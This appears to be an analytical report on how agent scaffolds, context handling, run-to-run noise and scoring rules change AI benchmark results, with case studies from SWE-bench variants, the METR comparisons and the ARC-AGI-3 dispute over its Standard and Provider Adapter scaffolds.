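In February 2026 METR tested whether vendors' products do better than its own general scaffolds. It measured the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. To gauge the uncertainty, it recalculated both comparisons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

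Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher on SWE-bench Pro in Claude Code than in SEAL. The two findings are compatible, since the tasks and the alternative scaffold were different, but together they mean that 9.5 points can't be treated as what Claude Code generally adds. METR also points out that people mostly use these products interactively. In many of its runs, GPT-5 in Codex ended by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

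Liu and Han did the most thorough test of whether the scaffold affects coding performance. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on two sets of SWE-bench Verified tasks, the 45 hardest and 447 others, with internet access blocked. They also reran every model in at least one scaffold without changing anything.

On the hard set, each of the three scaffolds scored best with two of the seven models, and two scaffolds tied on the remaining model. Averaged over the models, the scaffolds differed by at most 1.5 points, well within the noise. Four models also attempted the larger set, giving 12 comparisons between pairs of scaffolds, and the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of them. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the hard tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. Removing either Claude Code's file-editing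 tools or its command line changed Claude Opus 5's usual result by at most one task.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks of its repaired version of SWE-bench Pro.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

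The scaffolds' average scores ranged from 92.2% to 95.2%, a three-point spread that could easily determine whether a model is over a ceiling. Yet the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variance in whether a run solved its task. The model explained only 2.7%, although the models' average scores ranged from 88.5% to 97.1%. The rest came from differences in difficulty between tasks (32%) and variation between individual runs (65%).

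Inkling's scores also varied more than the average suggests, with 7.5 points between its best and worst scaffolds. On the 51 hardest tasks, it solved 21 (41%) in Pi and 32 (63%) in OpenCode, so it would be under a 50% ceiling in Pi and over it in OpenCode. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored close to 100% on the full set, so no scaffold could have helped them much.

Zhang and colleagues argue more broadly that, for long tasks and models of similar strength, the choice of scaffold often changes scores as much as the choice of model, or more. They say an experiment that varied both and found more variance between models than between scaffolds would refute this. The SWE-Bench Pro V2 grid is such an experiment, and the model mattered more in it, though they could reply that Inkling is too weak to count as comparable. In their own grid the scaffold mattered more, but the minimal scaffold there was very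 bare. Together, the two grids suggest that replacing a bare scaffold with a good one matters a great deal, and that choosing between two good ones usually matters less than choosing the model.

The choice of scaffold affects cost much more than accuracy. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), by Vats and Golev, compares three production scaffolds with two models on command-line tasks. The scaffold changed the share of tasks solved by at most 8 percentage points, but changed the token cost by a factor of 40. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, though Claude Code did not solve detectably more tasks. A spending limit can turn such a cost difference into a score difference, because the more expensive scaffold reaches the limit before finishing tasks it would otherwise have solved.

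Newer versions of a scaffold are not necessarily better either. Liu and Han cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues that held the model fixed and found no significant gain across 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, while token use nearly doubled.

### Noise between identical runs

Before attributing a difference in scores to the scaffold, a tester needs to know how much scores vary between identical runs. A small experiment on τ-bench illustrates the problem. In this customer service test, the agent talks to a simulated customer and has to leave the company's database in the right state. In *The Double Measurement Confound*, Zhang and colleagues ran three models on 15 of the test's retail tasks in each of the four scaffolds that come with it.

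| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o's score varies by 0.267 across scaffolds, a difference of four tasks. But when the team reran Sonnet 4.6 in the tool-calling scaffold with identical settings, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 because it succeeded at two tasks it had previously failed. No model's difference between its best and worst scaffold was statistically significant. There is still some reason to think that ReAct is worse on these tasks, since it came last for all three models. If the scaffolds were equally good and the models' results independent, the same scaffold would come last for all three by chance about once in 16 tries.

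Larger tests are noisy too, as Bjarnason and colleagues' repeated runs showed. Liu and Han compared the effect of changing the scaffold with that of repeating a run, by counting the tasks that changed from pass to fail, or the reverse, between two runs. On the 45 hard tasks, repeating a run changed the result on 13% of tasks at the median, changing the scaffold also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. Total scores moved less because many of the changes cancelled out.

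They also calculated that with 45 tasks and one run of each scaffold, a test would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. Even then, a single run can be misleading. On the larger set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored almost the same in all three scaffolds in the first run. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, which was statistically significant within that run. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

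Noise probably explains much of the 8-point difference in Vats and Golev's comparison, which ran each combination once on 50 tasks. It cannot explain Sonnet 4.5's 34-point drop on HAL, which amounts to 17 of 50 tasks. It is also unlikely to explain Opus 4.5's 9.5-point difference on SWE-bench Pro, whose original public set had 731 tasks.

### When the scaffold gets in the way

Large differences often arise because one scaffold stops the model from finishing work it could do. A short context window is the best-documented case. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested two configurations of one coding scaffold on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The plain configuration kept the whole conversation in the context window and stopped when the window was full. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled. It also corrected a few predictable command errors and, when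 the model kept repeating a failed command, told it to try something else. The table gives the number of tasks that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved completely.

| Context window | Plain | With shortening and reminders |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

In the smallest window, the model repaired an average of 49% of each task's failing tests, up from 28%. Three other models also improved there without any retuning of the scaffold. Devstral went from 22 solved tasks to 53. In the largest window, where the conversation almost never filled it, Qwen3.6 did equally well in both configurations. On SWE-bench Pro, a large gain in a small window also disappeared in the largest one.

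Lewis changed several features together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of shortening from that of the reminders. In the smallest window, the shortened runs also took about twice as many steps in total, because the plain runs kept ending early. The gap closed when space was no longer scarce, which is the useful result for a tester. Dan and colleagues gave their three models million-token windows, which may be one reason they found so little.

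Filling the context window doesn't always lower a model's score. When Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B in mini-SWE-agent, it filled its window in 11 of 45 hard tasks. In Claude Code and OpenCode, which summarise old text, it ran out of room in at most one run, but it still failed most of those 11 tasks.

A limit on the length of a single response can also lower a model's score. On Liu and Han's larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, while OpenCode didn't. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended at the limit, and all but one failed. With a higher limit, successful runs on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, just short of a statistically significant increase.

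Faults in how a scaffold connects to a test have similar effects, causing spurious failures in METR's sense. In the most extreme case, the minimal adapter in Claw-SWE-Bench lowered one scaffold's score by 54 points. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and it rescored those runs. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 comparison, 13 runs failed because Pi and OpenCode used a different version of a program than the grader did.

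A missing tool or missing information matters less when the scaffold offers another way to get the same result. *REAP* (2026) reports an experiment that compared two scaffolds on coding tasks from developers' everyday use of an agent. One had basic search tools, and the other had about three times as many tools, including ones for navigating code and diagnosing errors. Adding files of notes about the codebase raised the basic scaffold's success rate by 6.4 points. The notes did not help the advanced scaffold, because its tools already supplied the same information, and they sometimes hurt slightly. The advanced scaffold still did better overall, so the notes did not make up for everything the basic one lacked.

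Some gaps remain unexplained. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of its two OpenCode runs, but 21 and 20 in its mini-SWE-agent runs. Liu and Han found no fault that accounts for this 14-point lead, and on the larger set the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart. Inkling's weak result in Pi is also unexplained.

### Model strength and the kind of task

Models near a legal ceiling are likely to be strong. A strong model may need less help from its scaffold but may also make better use of what the scaffold offers, and a tester cannot assume in advance which effect will be larger. The coding results suggest that stronger models vary less between scaffolds. Opus 5.5 hardly changed, and the weakest of the three models in SWE-Bench Pro V2 varied most. Scores near 100% exaggerate this pattern because they cannot rise much further, but Opus 5.5 was also steady on the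 45 hard tasks, of which it failed about a fifth. On GAIA's harder questions, however, the strongest Claude model gained the most from a change of scaffold.

How much a model's score depends on the scaffold may have more to do with its training than its strength. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues on models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold. Those models lost up to 29 points when switched to another scaffold, while the original models' scores varied far less.

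The scaffold's effect also seems to depend on the kind of task. Liu and Han tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet-editing tasks and ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between any two scaffolds. On 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next. GAIA, which depends on web searches, produced some of the largest differences. One possible reason is that a model can do nearly everything in a code repository from the command line, so extra tools add little. On the web, the scaffold determines what the model sees of each page and what it can do there. That would also explain why rankings on a web-browsing test were so unstable.

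### Whether rankings survive

If a change of scaffold raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. If it helps some models more than others, the ranking can change. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, define inter-scaffold reliability to measure this. It compares two scaffolds, drawn at random, that run the same models on the same n tasks:

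ρ = (M + I/n) / (M + I/n + A + E/n)

M is the variance from lasting differences between models, I is the variance from some models being better at particular tasks, and A is the variance from some models suiting particular scaffolds. E is the remaining variance, including chance. With many tasks, I/n and E/n are close to zero and the formula is approximately M/(M + A). If M is 4 and A is 1, the reliability is 0.8 and the two scaffolds rank the models similarly. Swapping those values lowers the reliability to 0.2, and which model looks best then depends largely on the scaffold.

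Hardy and colleagues estimated the reliability for each of HAL's nine tests from nearly 30,000 runs. It was highest (0.852) on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of published research, and lowest (0.151) on Online-Mind2Web, which consists of tasks on real websites. These estimates are rough because HAL used only two or three scaffolds per test. The 95% intervals run from 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard and from 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web. They don't overlap, which suggests that reliability does differ between the two tests.

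Model rankings hold when the scaffold changes on a test like CORE-Bench Hard because the differences in ability between models are large compared with how much each model gains from a particular scaffold. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) finds that rankings held approximately on all eight tests it studied, and suggests two reasons. One is that it is hard to build a scaffold that lifts a weak model above a much stronger one on a difficult test. The other is that scaffolds tailored to one family of models may be a minority, so they have less effect on the results in a large sample. Neither reason rules out a change in the order of two models with similar ability.

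Adding tasks doesn't fix an unreliable ranking, because it shrinks I/n and E/n but doesn't change A. Testing in more scaffolds would help more. Hardy and colleagues also calculated how reliably each test ranks the underlying models, given the few scaffolds HAL used. An unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise that reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153 for Online-Mind2Web, and by no more than about 0.1 for any test.

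High inter-scaffold reliability isn't enough for a legal ceiling, which depends on the score itself. The reliability formula leaves out any gain or loss that all models share, because a shared change doesn't affect their order. On HAL, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each lost 34 points when they moved from SWE-Agent to the general-purpose scaffold, so their order and the gap between them stayed the same. Yet with a 40% ceiling, both models would be illegal in SWE-Agent and legal in the general-purpose scaffold. Hardy and colleagues found that, on every test, scores were substantially less reliable than rankings.

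### Relying on one reference scaffold

A reference scaffold is one published scaffold that a tester uses for every model. For coding, the evidence supports using one if the context window and other limits are generous and somebody has checked the adapter. Switching to another good scaffold would then usually move the score by no more than about 5 points. A model that scores 60% in the reference scaffold would therefore probably stay under a legal ceiling of 80% in another good scaffold, but a model that scores 77% needs more testing.

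For such a model, the tester should repeat the reference run and then try at least one scaffold with a different design, on several hundred tasks if the test has that many. Starace makes a similar recommendation, because even one alternative shows whether a score depends heavily on the scaffold. If the alternative scores higher by more than the variation between repeated runs, the tester should run it again to rule out luck and read the failed runs to find the cause. If the higher score recurs, it is the better measure of what the model can do. For web and general-assistant tasks, the tester should use several scaffolds from the start, because scores there have differed more between scaffolds and the rankings have been less stable.

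A single reference scaffold may also suit some models better than others. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so METR's main comparison used each model in its better scaffold. If a law required either scaffold for all models, the test would probably understate the capability of one of these two. Developers would also know which scaffold the law used. A developer that trained its model mainly on records from a different scaffold could get a low official score, intentionally or not, while its customers used the model in the scaffold where it works best.

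## The ARC-AGI-3 case: one model, two scores

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle-game test in March 2026 and ran every model with the same minimal scaffold. The test now has two reference scaffolds, and in September the foundation published a best score with each for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model's best score was 62.7% with the minimal scaffold and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own memory features.

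### The games and the scoring

The test consists of 135 turn-based games. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and avoided anything close to an existing video game. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to find out by experiment what each action does and how to win. Every game has at least six levels, starting with an easy tutorial, and the later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

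The ARC Prize Foundation divides the games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The Foundation shows the 55 semi-private games only to companies whose models it is testing, and bases official scores on them. It keeps the other 55 for its prize competition. A game qualified only if at least two of about ten members of the public finished it on first sight. Some games are still much harder for people than others. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the public games, reports that all 10 people who tried r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

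The score rewards a model for needing few actions. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning and tool calls are free. The score for each completed level is

S = min((h/a)², 1.15),

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed that level. Suppose people needed 30 actions for level 4 of a six-level game and the model needed 40. Its level score is (30/40)² = 0.5625, or about 56%. With 60 actions it would get 25%. With 25 actions the squared ratio would be 1.44, which the cap reduces to 1.15.

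Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more, and the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. If the model matched the baseline on levels 1 to 3, scored 0.5625 on level 4 and never finished level 5, its game score would be (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.5625) / 21, or 39%. Another cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/21 or 48%, however quickly the model played them. The test score is the average over all games, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that a model solved half of them. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set.

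The scoring rule has changed, and the Foundation's paper describes it inconsistently. The paper's formula for scoring a level puts the cap inside the square, which would allow a score of 1.32, but its text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give the maximum as 1.15 (115%). In April 2026 the Foundation raised the cap from 1.00 to 1.15 and changed the baseline from the second-best human to the median human, which together added about half a point to scores on average. A new scoring version can have a larger effect on a particular system's score. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) rescored another team's published runs on the public games with the current software, and the result rose from 36.1% to 39.0%.

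### A leaderboard without a scaffold

At the release in March, the Foundation barred scaffolds from its official leaderboard. It wanted the leaderboard to show how well models handle problems that nobody prepared them for, and it saw two ways a scaffold could prevent this. The scaffold's author might have seen the games (a scaffold that only replays human moves scores 100% on the public set). Even an author who had not seen the scored games might write in strategies for games of this kind, and the score would then partly measure the author's intelligence. The human testers had received no briefing or tools, and the Foundation wanted to test models under the same conditions.

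The leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on the semi-private games at release, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top.

"No scaffold" meant a very small scaffold. A program still passed boards and moves between the game and the model. It also controlled what the model saw of its own past, keeping the model's visible replies from earlier turns but not its private reasoning.

### What the model lost between moves

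GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% on the semi-private games puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had finished Pokémon FireRed and solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's researchers reviewed some of its attempts and traced much of the poor performance to two features of the official scaffold. In July 2026 they reported that changing both raised Sol's score on the public games at max effort from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

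One change kept the model's reasoning between actions. A reasoning model works through a problem in text the user doesn't see, then gives a short visible reply. The official scaffold discarded the hidden text after every action. In the public game g50t, for example, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's previous path. Suppose the model rewinds, sees the ghost step on a switch, and concludes in its reasoning that a ghost can hold the switch while the player walks on. On the next turn, the model can see its past moves and visible replies but not that reasoning, so it has to work out the rule again before choosing a key. This uses more tokens every turn, and the model may reach a different conclusion each time, so it can abandon a ten-move plan after three moves.

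The other change concerned old moves. The official scaffold dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 boards. Even the two shortest games that Fox and colleagues' agents consistently finished took much longer, with medians of 157 and 213 actions. By the middle of a game, the model could no longer see the tutorial level, where it had learned what the keys do.

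OpenAI replaced this truncation with compaction, in which the model summarises the older part of a long conversation and continues from the summary. With both changes, the model can retain the rule about ghosts from the first level to the last. It also has less to work out on each turn, which is why it uses fewer tokens.

These findings suggest another explanation for some earlier failures. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. GPT-5.5 often found the right idea but failed to commit to it. In a public game with mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect but kept returning to theories based on Tetris, Frogger and Pong. ARC Prize attributed this to the model's difficulty compressing what it had seen into a rule. A scaffold that deletes the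 model's conclusions after every move could produce similar behaviour, which would make the failure spurious in METR's sense.

Other failures seem to reflect the model's own limits. Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level of another public game with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then kept applying the theory to the second level, where it didn't work. Better memory would not have helped, because the problem was the theory, which the model had remembered.

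### Astra's twelve scores

ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games with two scaffolds at six levels of reasoning effort. The Standard scaffold is minimal and lets the model carry notes forward in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that each model's developer offers, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
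|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did with the Standard scaffold at max effort. Changing the effort level moved the score by up to 45 points with the Standard scaffold, but by only about 3 with the Provider Adapter. Much of the gain from extra effort in the Standard scaffold may therefore have come from redoing the work of understanding the game.

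The Provider Adapter runs scored better and were also cheaper. The most expensive one cost less than the cheapest run with the Standard scaffold. Across the public and semi-private games, ARC Prize found 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both scaffolds. On these, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast. A $25,000 spending cap would have cut short every Standard run but no Provider Adapter run.

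Oddly, Astra did worse in the Standard scaffold at low reasoning effort than with none. Each figure comes from a single run, so this could be chance. The scaffold may also explain it, because it carries the visible reply forward, and a model without private reasoning has to do its thinking in that reply.

ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact shorthand for its notes, recording in a few words details such as the turn number, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way it was facing. This probably helped Astra reach 62.7%, when no model had passed 1% six months earlier. Memory features alone would not have taken an older model to 99.9%. Sol had much the same features in OpenAI's experiment and scored 38.3%, though that was on the public games.

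Many readers instead saw Astra's 99.9% compared with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the two scores circulated together, including in the outlet's own launch coverage. Both scores are from the semi-private games, but Sol used the Standard scaffold and Astra used the Provider Adapter. With the Standard scaffold, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

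### Facts a model can look up again

In the coding comparisons, dropping or shortening old text mattered mainly when the context window was small. Memory mattered far more in these games, and *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) offers an explanation. Losing a fact does little harm if the model can look it up again, but a model that can't may fail the task.

Lencevicius, a researcher at Microsoft, tested this with short artificial tasks. The model learned a fact early in each task and, after some routine steps, had to choose the matching answer from ten options. In half of the tasks, it could take an extra step to see the fact again. The table shows how many tasks GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost model, answered correctly out of 200 of each kind. In all of these tasks, the model had seen the fact directly, and the scaffold with the short history had since dropped it.

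| Scaffold | Fact available again | Fact not available again |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the full history | 200 | 200 |
| Drops the oldest turns | 200 | 15 |

Luna looked up the missing fact when it could, with a little extra effort and no loss of accuracy. Otherwise it guessed, and did no better than chance. Claude Haiku 5.5 answered all 200 questions correctly when it could look up the fact and none when it couldn't, though it declined to choose instead of guessing. Deleting the fact was therefore harmless when the model could look it up again. This is more useful to know than that the models failed without the fact, since, as Lencevicius acknowledges, a model obviously can't use a fact it no longer has.

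Losing earlier context is mostly harmless in a code repository. If the scaffold drops the text of the date library during the leap-year repair, the model can reopen the file, and its half-finished edit is still on the disk. Lencevicius cites an argument by Wang and colleagues that an agent's earlier reasoning matters less once its results are in code, files or test output. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, however, the rule the model worked out on level 1 exists only in its reasoning and notes. If those are dropped, the model may be able to rediscover the rule by experiment, but every experiment counts as an action. If the model would otherwise match a baseline of 30 actions, taking 15 more to relearn the controls lowers its level score from 100% to 44%.

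Fox and colleagues at Duke University found the same contrast in the games themselves. Their scaffold, PRO-LONG, writes every action and every board to a file that the agent can search with code. On the public games, with a limit of 500 actions per game, GPT-5.5 in Codex averaged 24.0% without this file and 41.2% with it. When they made Codex compact the conversation at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, the score without the file fell, but the score with it did not, at 44.3%.

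To find out which part of the Provider Adapter changes the score, Lencevicius also ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games, changing the scaffold in steps. The first step replaced truncation with summaries. The second removed an instruction inviting the model to put anything worth remembering in its reply. The last added retained reasoning, which completed the Provider Adapter. Scores are in percent.

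| Game | Standard | Summaries and note instruction | Summaries only | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 18.1 | 100.0 | 18.1 | 100.0 |
| SB26 | 5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| R11L | 6.5 | 11.2 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| CD82 | 6.9 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 73.0 |
| Average | 9.2 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 71.8 |

Summaries with the note instruction recovered 54 of the 63 points between the two scaffolds, without any retained reasoning. If this holds generally, a tester could remove most of the disadvantage without relying on a developer's hidden memory features. But Lencevicius chose these games partly because they had a large gap, and each score comes from one run. Two runs of FT09 with the Standard scaffold scored 58.2% and 18.1%. An earlier FT09 run with summaries only scored 71.4%, and using it instead would cut the share of the gap closed by retained reasoning from 57% to 35%. The evidence that summaries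 help is stronger. Scores rose in all four games when summaries replaced truncation, and the FT09 score would still have risen if measured from the higher Standard run of 58.2%.

The results on SB26 and CD82 seem to conflict with those of Fox and colleagues, who found that their log added little on both games because the current board largely shows the rules. The results probably differ because their agent, even without the log, had Codex's memory and could save its own notes to files, while Gemini in the Standard scaffold had no such memory and could not save notes. A modest amount of memory may be enough for these two games, whereas others need the full record. In m0r0, for example, where the player moves two blocks through a maze at once, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it.

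Memory was not enough for Gemini to finish R11L, a game that every human tester finished. Gemini scored 14.3%, exactly the maximum for completing two of the six levels, and it got no further with the Provider Adapter.

### The Duke scaffold

OpenAI's experiment suggests that a scaffold can hide what a model can do. In March, the Foundation had drawn almost the opposite lesson from an earlier scaffold by the Duke team, that a scaffold can produce high scores that are weak evidence of what the model can do. The Foundation had hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games, then ran the scaffolds on the full public set, most of which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with Duke's. On BP35, it scored 0% with and without the scaffold.

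The Foundation concluded that models could read the boards and reply in the required format, since Opus 4.6 did both in TR87. It also concluded that the gains from specially engineered scaffolds don't carry over to unfamiliar games. The second conclusion is weaker. The scaffold did carry over to at least one new game, since TR87 wasn't among the three games the researchers had worked with. BP35 is also unusually hard. Half of the people who tried TR87 finished it, compared with one in seven for BP35.

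The Duke team's later results suggest that a model with this kind of scaffold can make progress on BP35. With PRO-LONG and up to 2,000 actions per game, Claude Fable 5 scored 97.4% on the public set, counting the better run where a game had two. A zero on any one game would have limited the average to 96%, so Fable 5 must have made progress on BP35, which was also one of the most expensive games. Fable 5 is much stronger than Opus 4.6 and used a newer scaffold, and either difference could explain the change.

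Even so, the two results show that testing a scaffold on only a few tasks can mislead. A tester who tried Duke's scaffold only on BP35 would have called it useless, while a tester with only the TR87 result would have thought that Opus 4.6 had nearly mastered the test. On the full public set, with PRO-LONG and 500 actions, Opus 4.6 averaged 42.4%.

### Neutral interface or deployed settings

ARC Prize defends the Standard scaffold on the grounds that it gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, with all the information needed to solve the games. The model alone decides what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn any skill a human can and do so as efficiently, should be able to win under these conditions. Developers' own memory features also make models harder to compare, because outsiders can't read the reasoning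 that passes between requests and each company's features work differently.

OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings its customers use. It trains its models to keep their reasoning and to continue from summaries, and both features are standard in ChatGPT and Codex. A scaffold that removes them tests the model under conditions few users would encounter. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but the settings aren't specific to puzzle games, and any developer can turn them on.

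The comparison with people supports OpenAI's position more than ARC Prize acknowledges. The human testers had no notepad or code interpreter, but they remembered their thinking from the previous move. A scaffold that discards reasoning leaves the model without that memory. Using the same interface for every model is also neutral only if the models depend on it equally. Discarding reasoning hurts a model trained to keep it more than a model that writes everything into its replies.

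François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted part of this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepted general settings that are open to all API users, but still ruled out scaffolds made for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", which he considered acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. The article's headline comparison also has a parity problem, because Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games, while Claude Opus 5's 30.2% is an official score, which means it comes from the semi-private games.

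For a capability ceiling, OpenAI's argument is stronger, because a law about dangerous ability has to cover the model as people will use it. ARC Prize instead asks how much a model can do with little support, and the Standard scaffold remains a reasonable way to measure that.

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now provides for both scaffolds, with separate and clearly labelled results. If the Foundation ever gives a model tools, it will declare them. It bars web search, which could leak the semi-private games. It bases each score on a single run and publishes replays of the games. The policy also limits the cost of each semi-private run to $10,000, which all twelve of Astra's runs exceeded.

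The Foundation has reversed its account of how the game sets compare. In its April paper, it called the public games "materially easier" than the private ones. In its policy, it calls the public games harder than the semi-private ones and expects a system's scores on those two sets to be within 15 points of each other. With the Standard scaffold, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the earlier description better. There is no reliable way to convert a score on one set into a score on the other.

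ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores by model, gives one ARC-AGI-3 score for each entry without naming the scaffold. By 20 November it included 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. It also lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, which is Sol's score with the Standard scaffold, and GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches Astra's score with the Provider Adapter. Anyone who compares those two scores repeats the mistaken comparison that circulated when Astra came out.

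## Counting attempts and choosing among answers

ARC Prize bases each official ARC-AGI-3 score on a single run. Many other testers have the model attempt every task several times and need a rule for turning those attempts into one score. In one recent experiment, the same recorded answers scored 21% under one rule and 77% under another.

### One set of answers, several scores

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) had OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, answer 512 GSM8K questions 32 times each, then scored the same 16,384 answers in several ways.

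| How the 32 answers to a question become one result | Score |
|---|---|
| Average over single answers | 20.9% |
| Submit the most common answer | 45.5% |
| Submit an answer that a perfect checker accepts | 77.2% |
| The same, with 10% of the checker's verdicts wrong | 53.1% |
| The same, with 30% wrong | 28.7% |
| The same, with 50% wrong | 21.1% |
| Submit an answer in the right format | 21.3% |

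The 20.9% is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Repeating the test and averaging the results makes the estimate of pass@1 more precise but doesn't systematically raise it. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Here, pass@32 is 77.2%.

A majority vote submits the answer that comes up most often. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) made the method popular. It sampled 40 answers per question, and voting raised arithmetic scores for all four models it tested. Voting needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers. Two correct repairs of the leap-year bug might not share a line of code, so a vote could not count them as the same answer.

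In best-of-n, a selector (a rule or program) picks one of n attempts, and only that one counts. The best-of-n score equals pass@n if the selector is perfect, but it is usually lower with a real selector. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls this difference the "generation-verification gap".

Chen, Tworek and colleagues found the same pattern in 2021. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, they tested Codex-S, a further-trained version of OpenAI's original Codex model (not today's coding agent of the same name), on 164 short programming problems. It solved 37.7% with one attempt per problem. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 44.5% when they submitted the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, and 77.5% when they submitted one that passed the tests. They describe pass@k as a choice by an "oracle" that already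 knows the tests.

### Calculating pass@k

Suppose a model repairs the leap-year bug in 5% of its attempts, and each attempt starts afresh, so that the outcome of one doesn't affect the next. One attempt fails with probability 0.95, and 20 attempts all fail with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one success is the remaining 64%. For any success rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

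The tester doesn't know p, only how many recorded attempts succeeded. Chen and colleagues point out that putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a biased result. The result is too low on average because the curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

Their unbiased estimator avoids this. The tester records n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes, c. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain a success:

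pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

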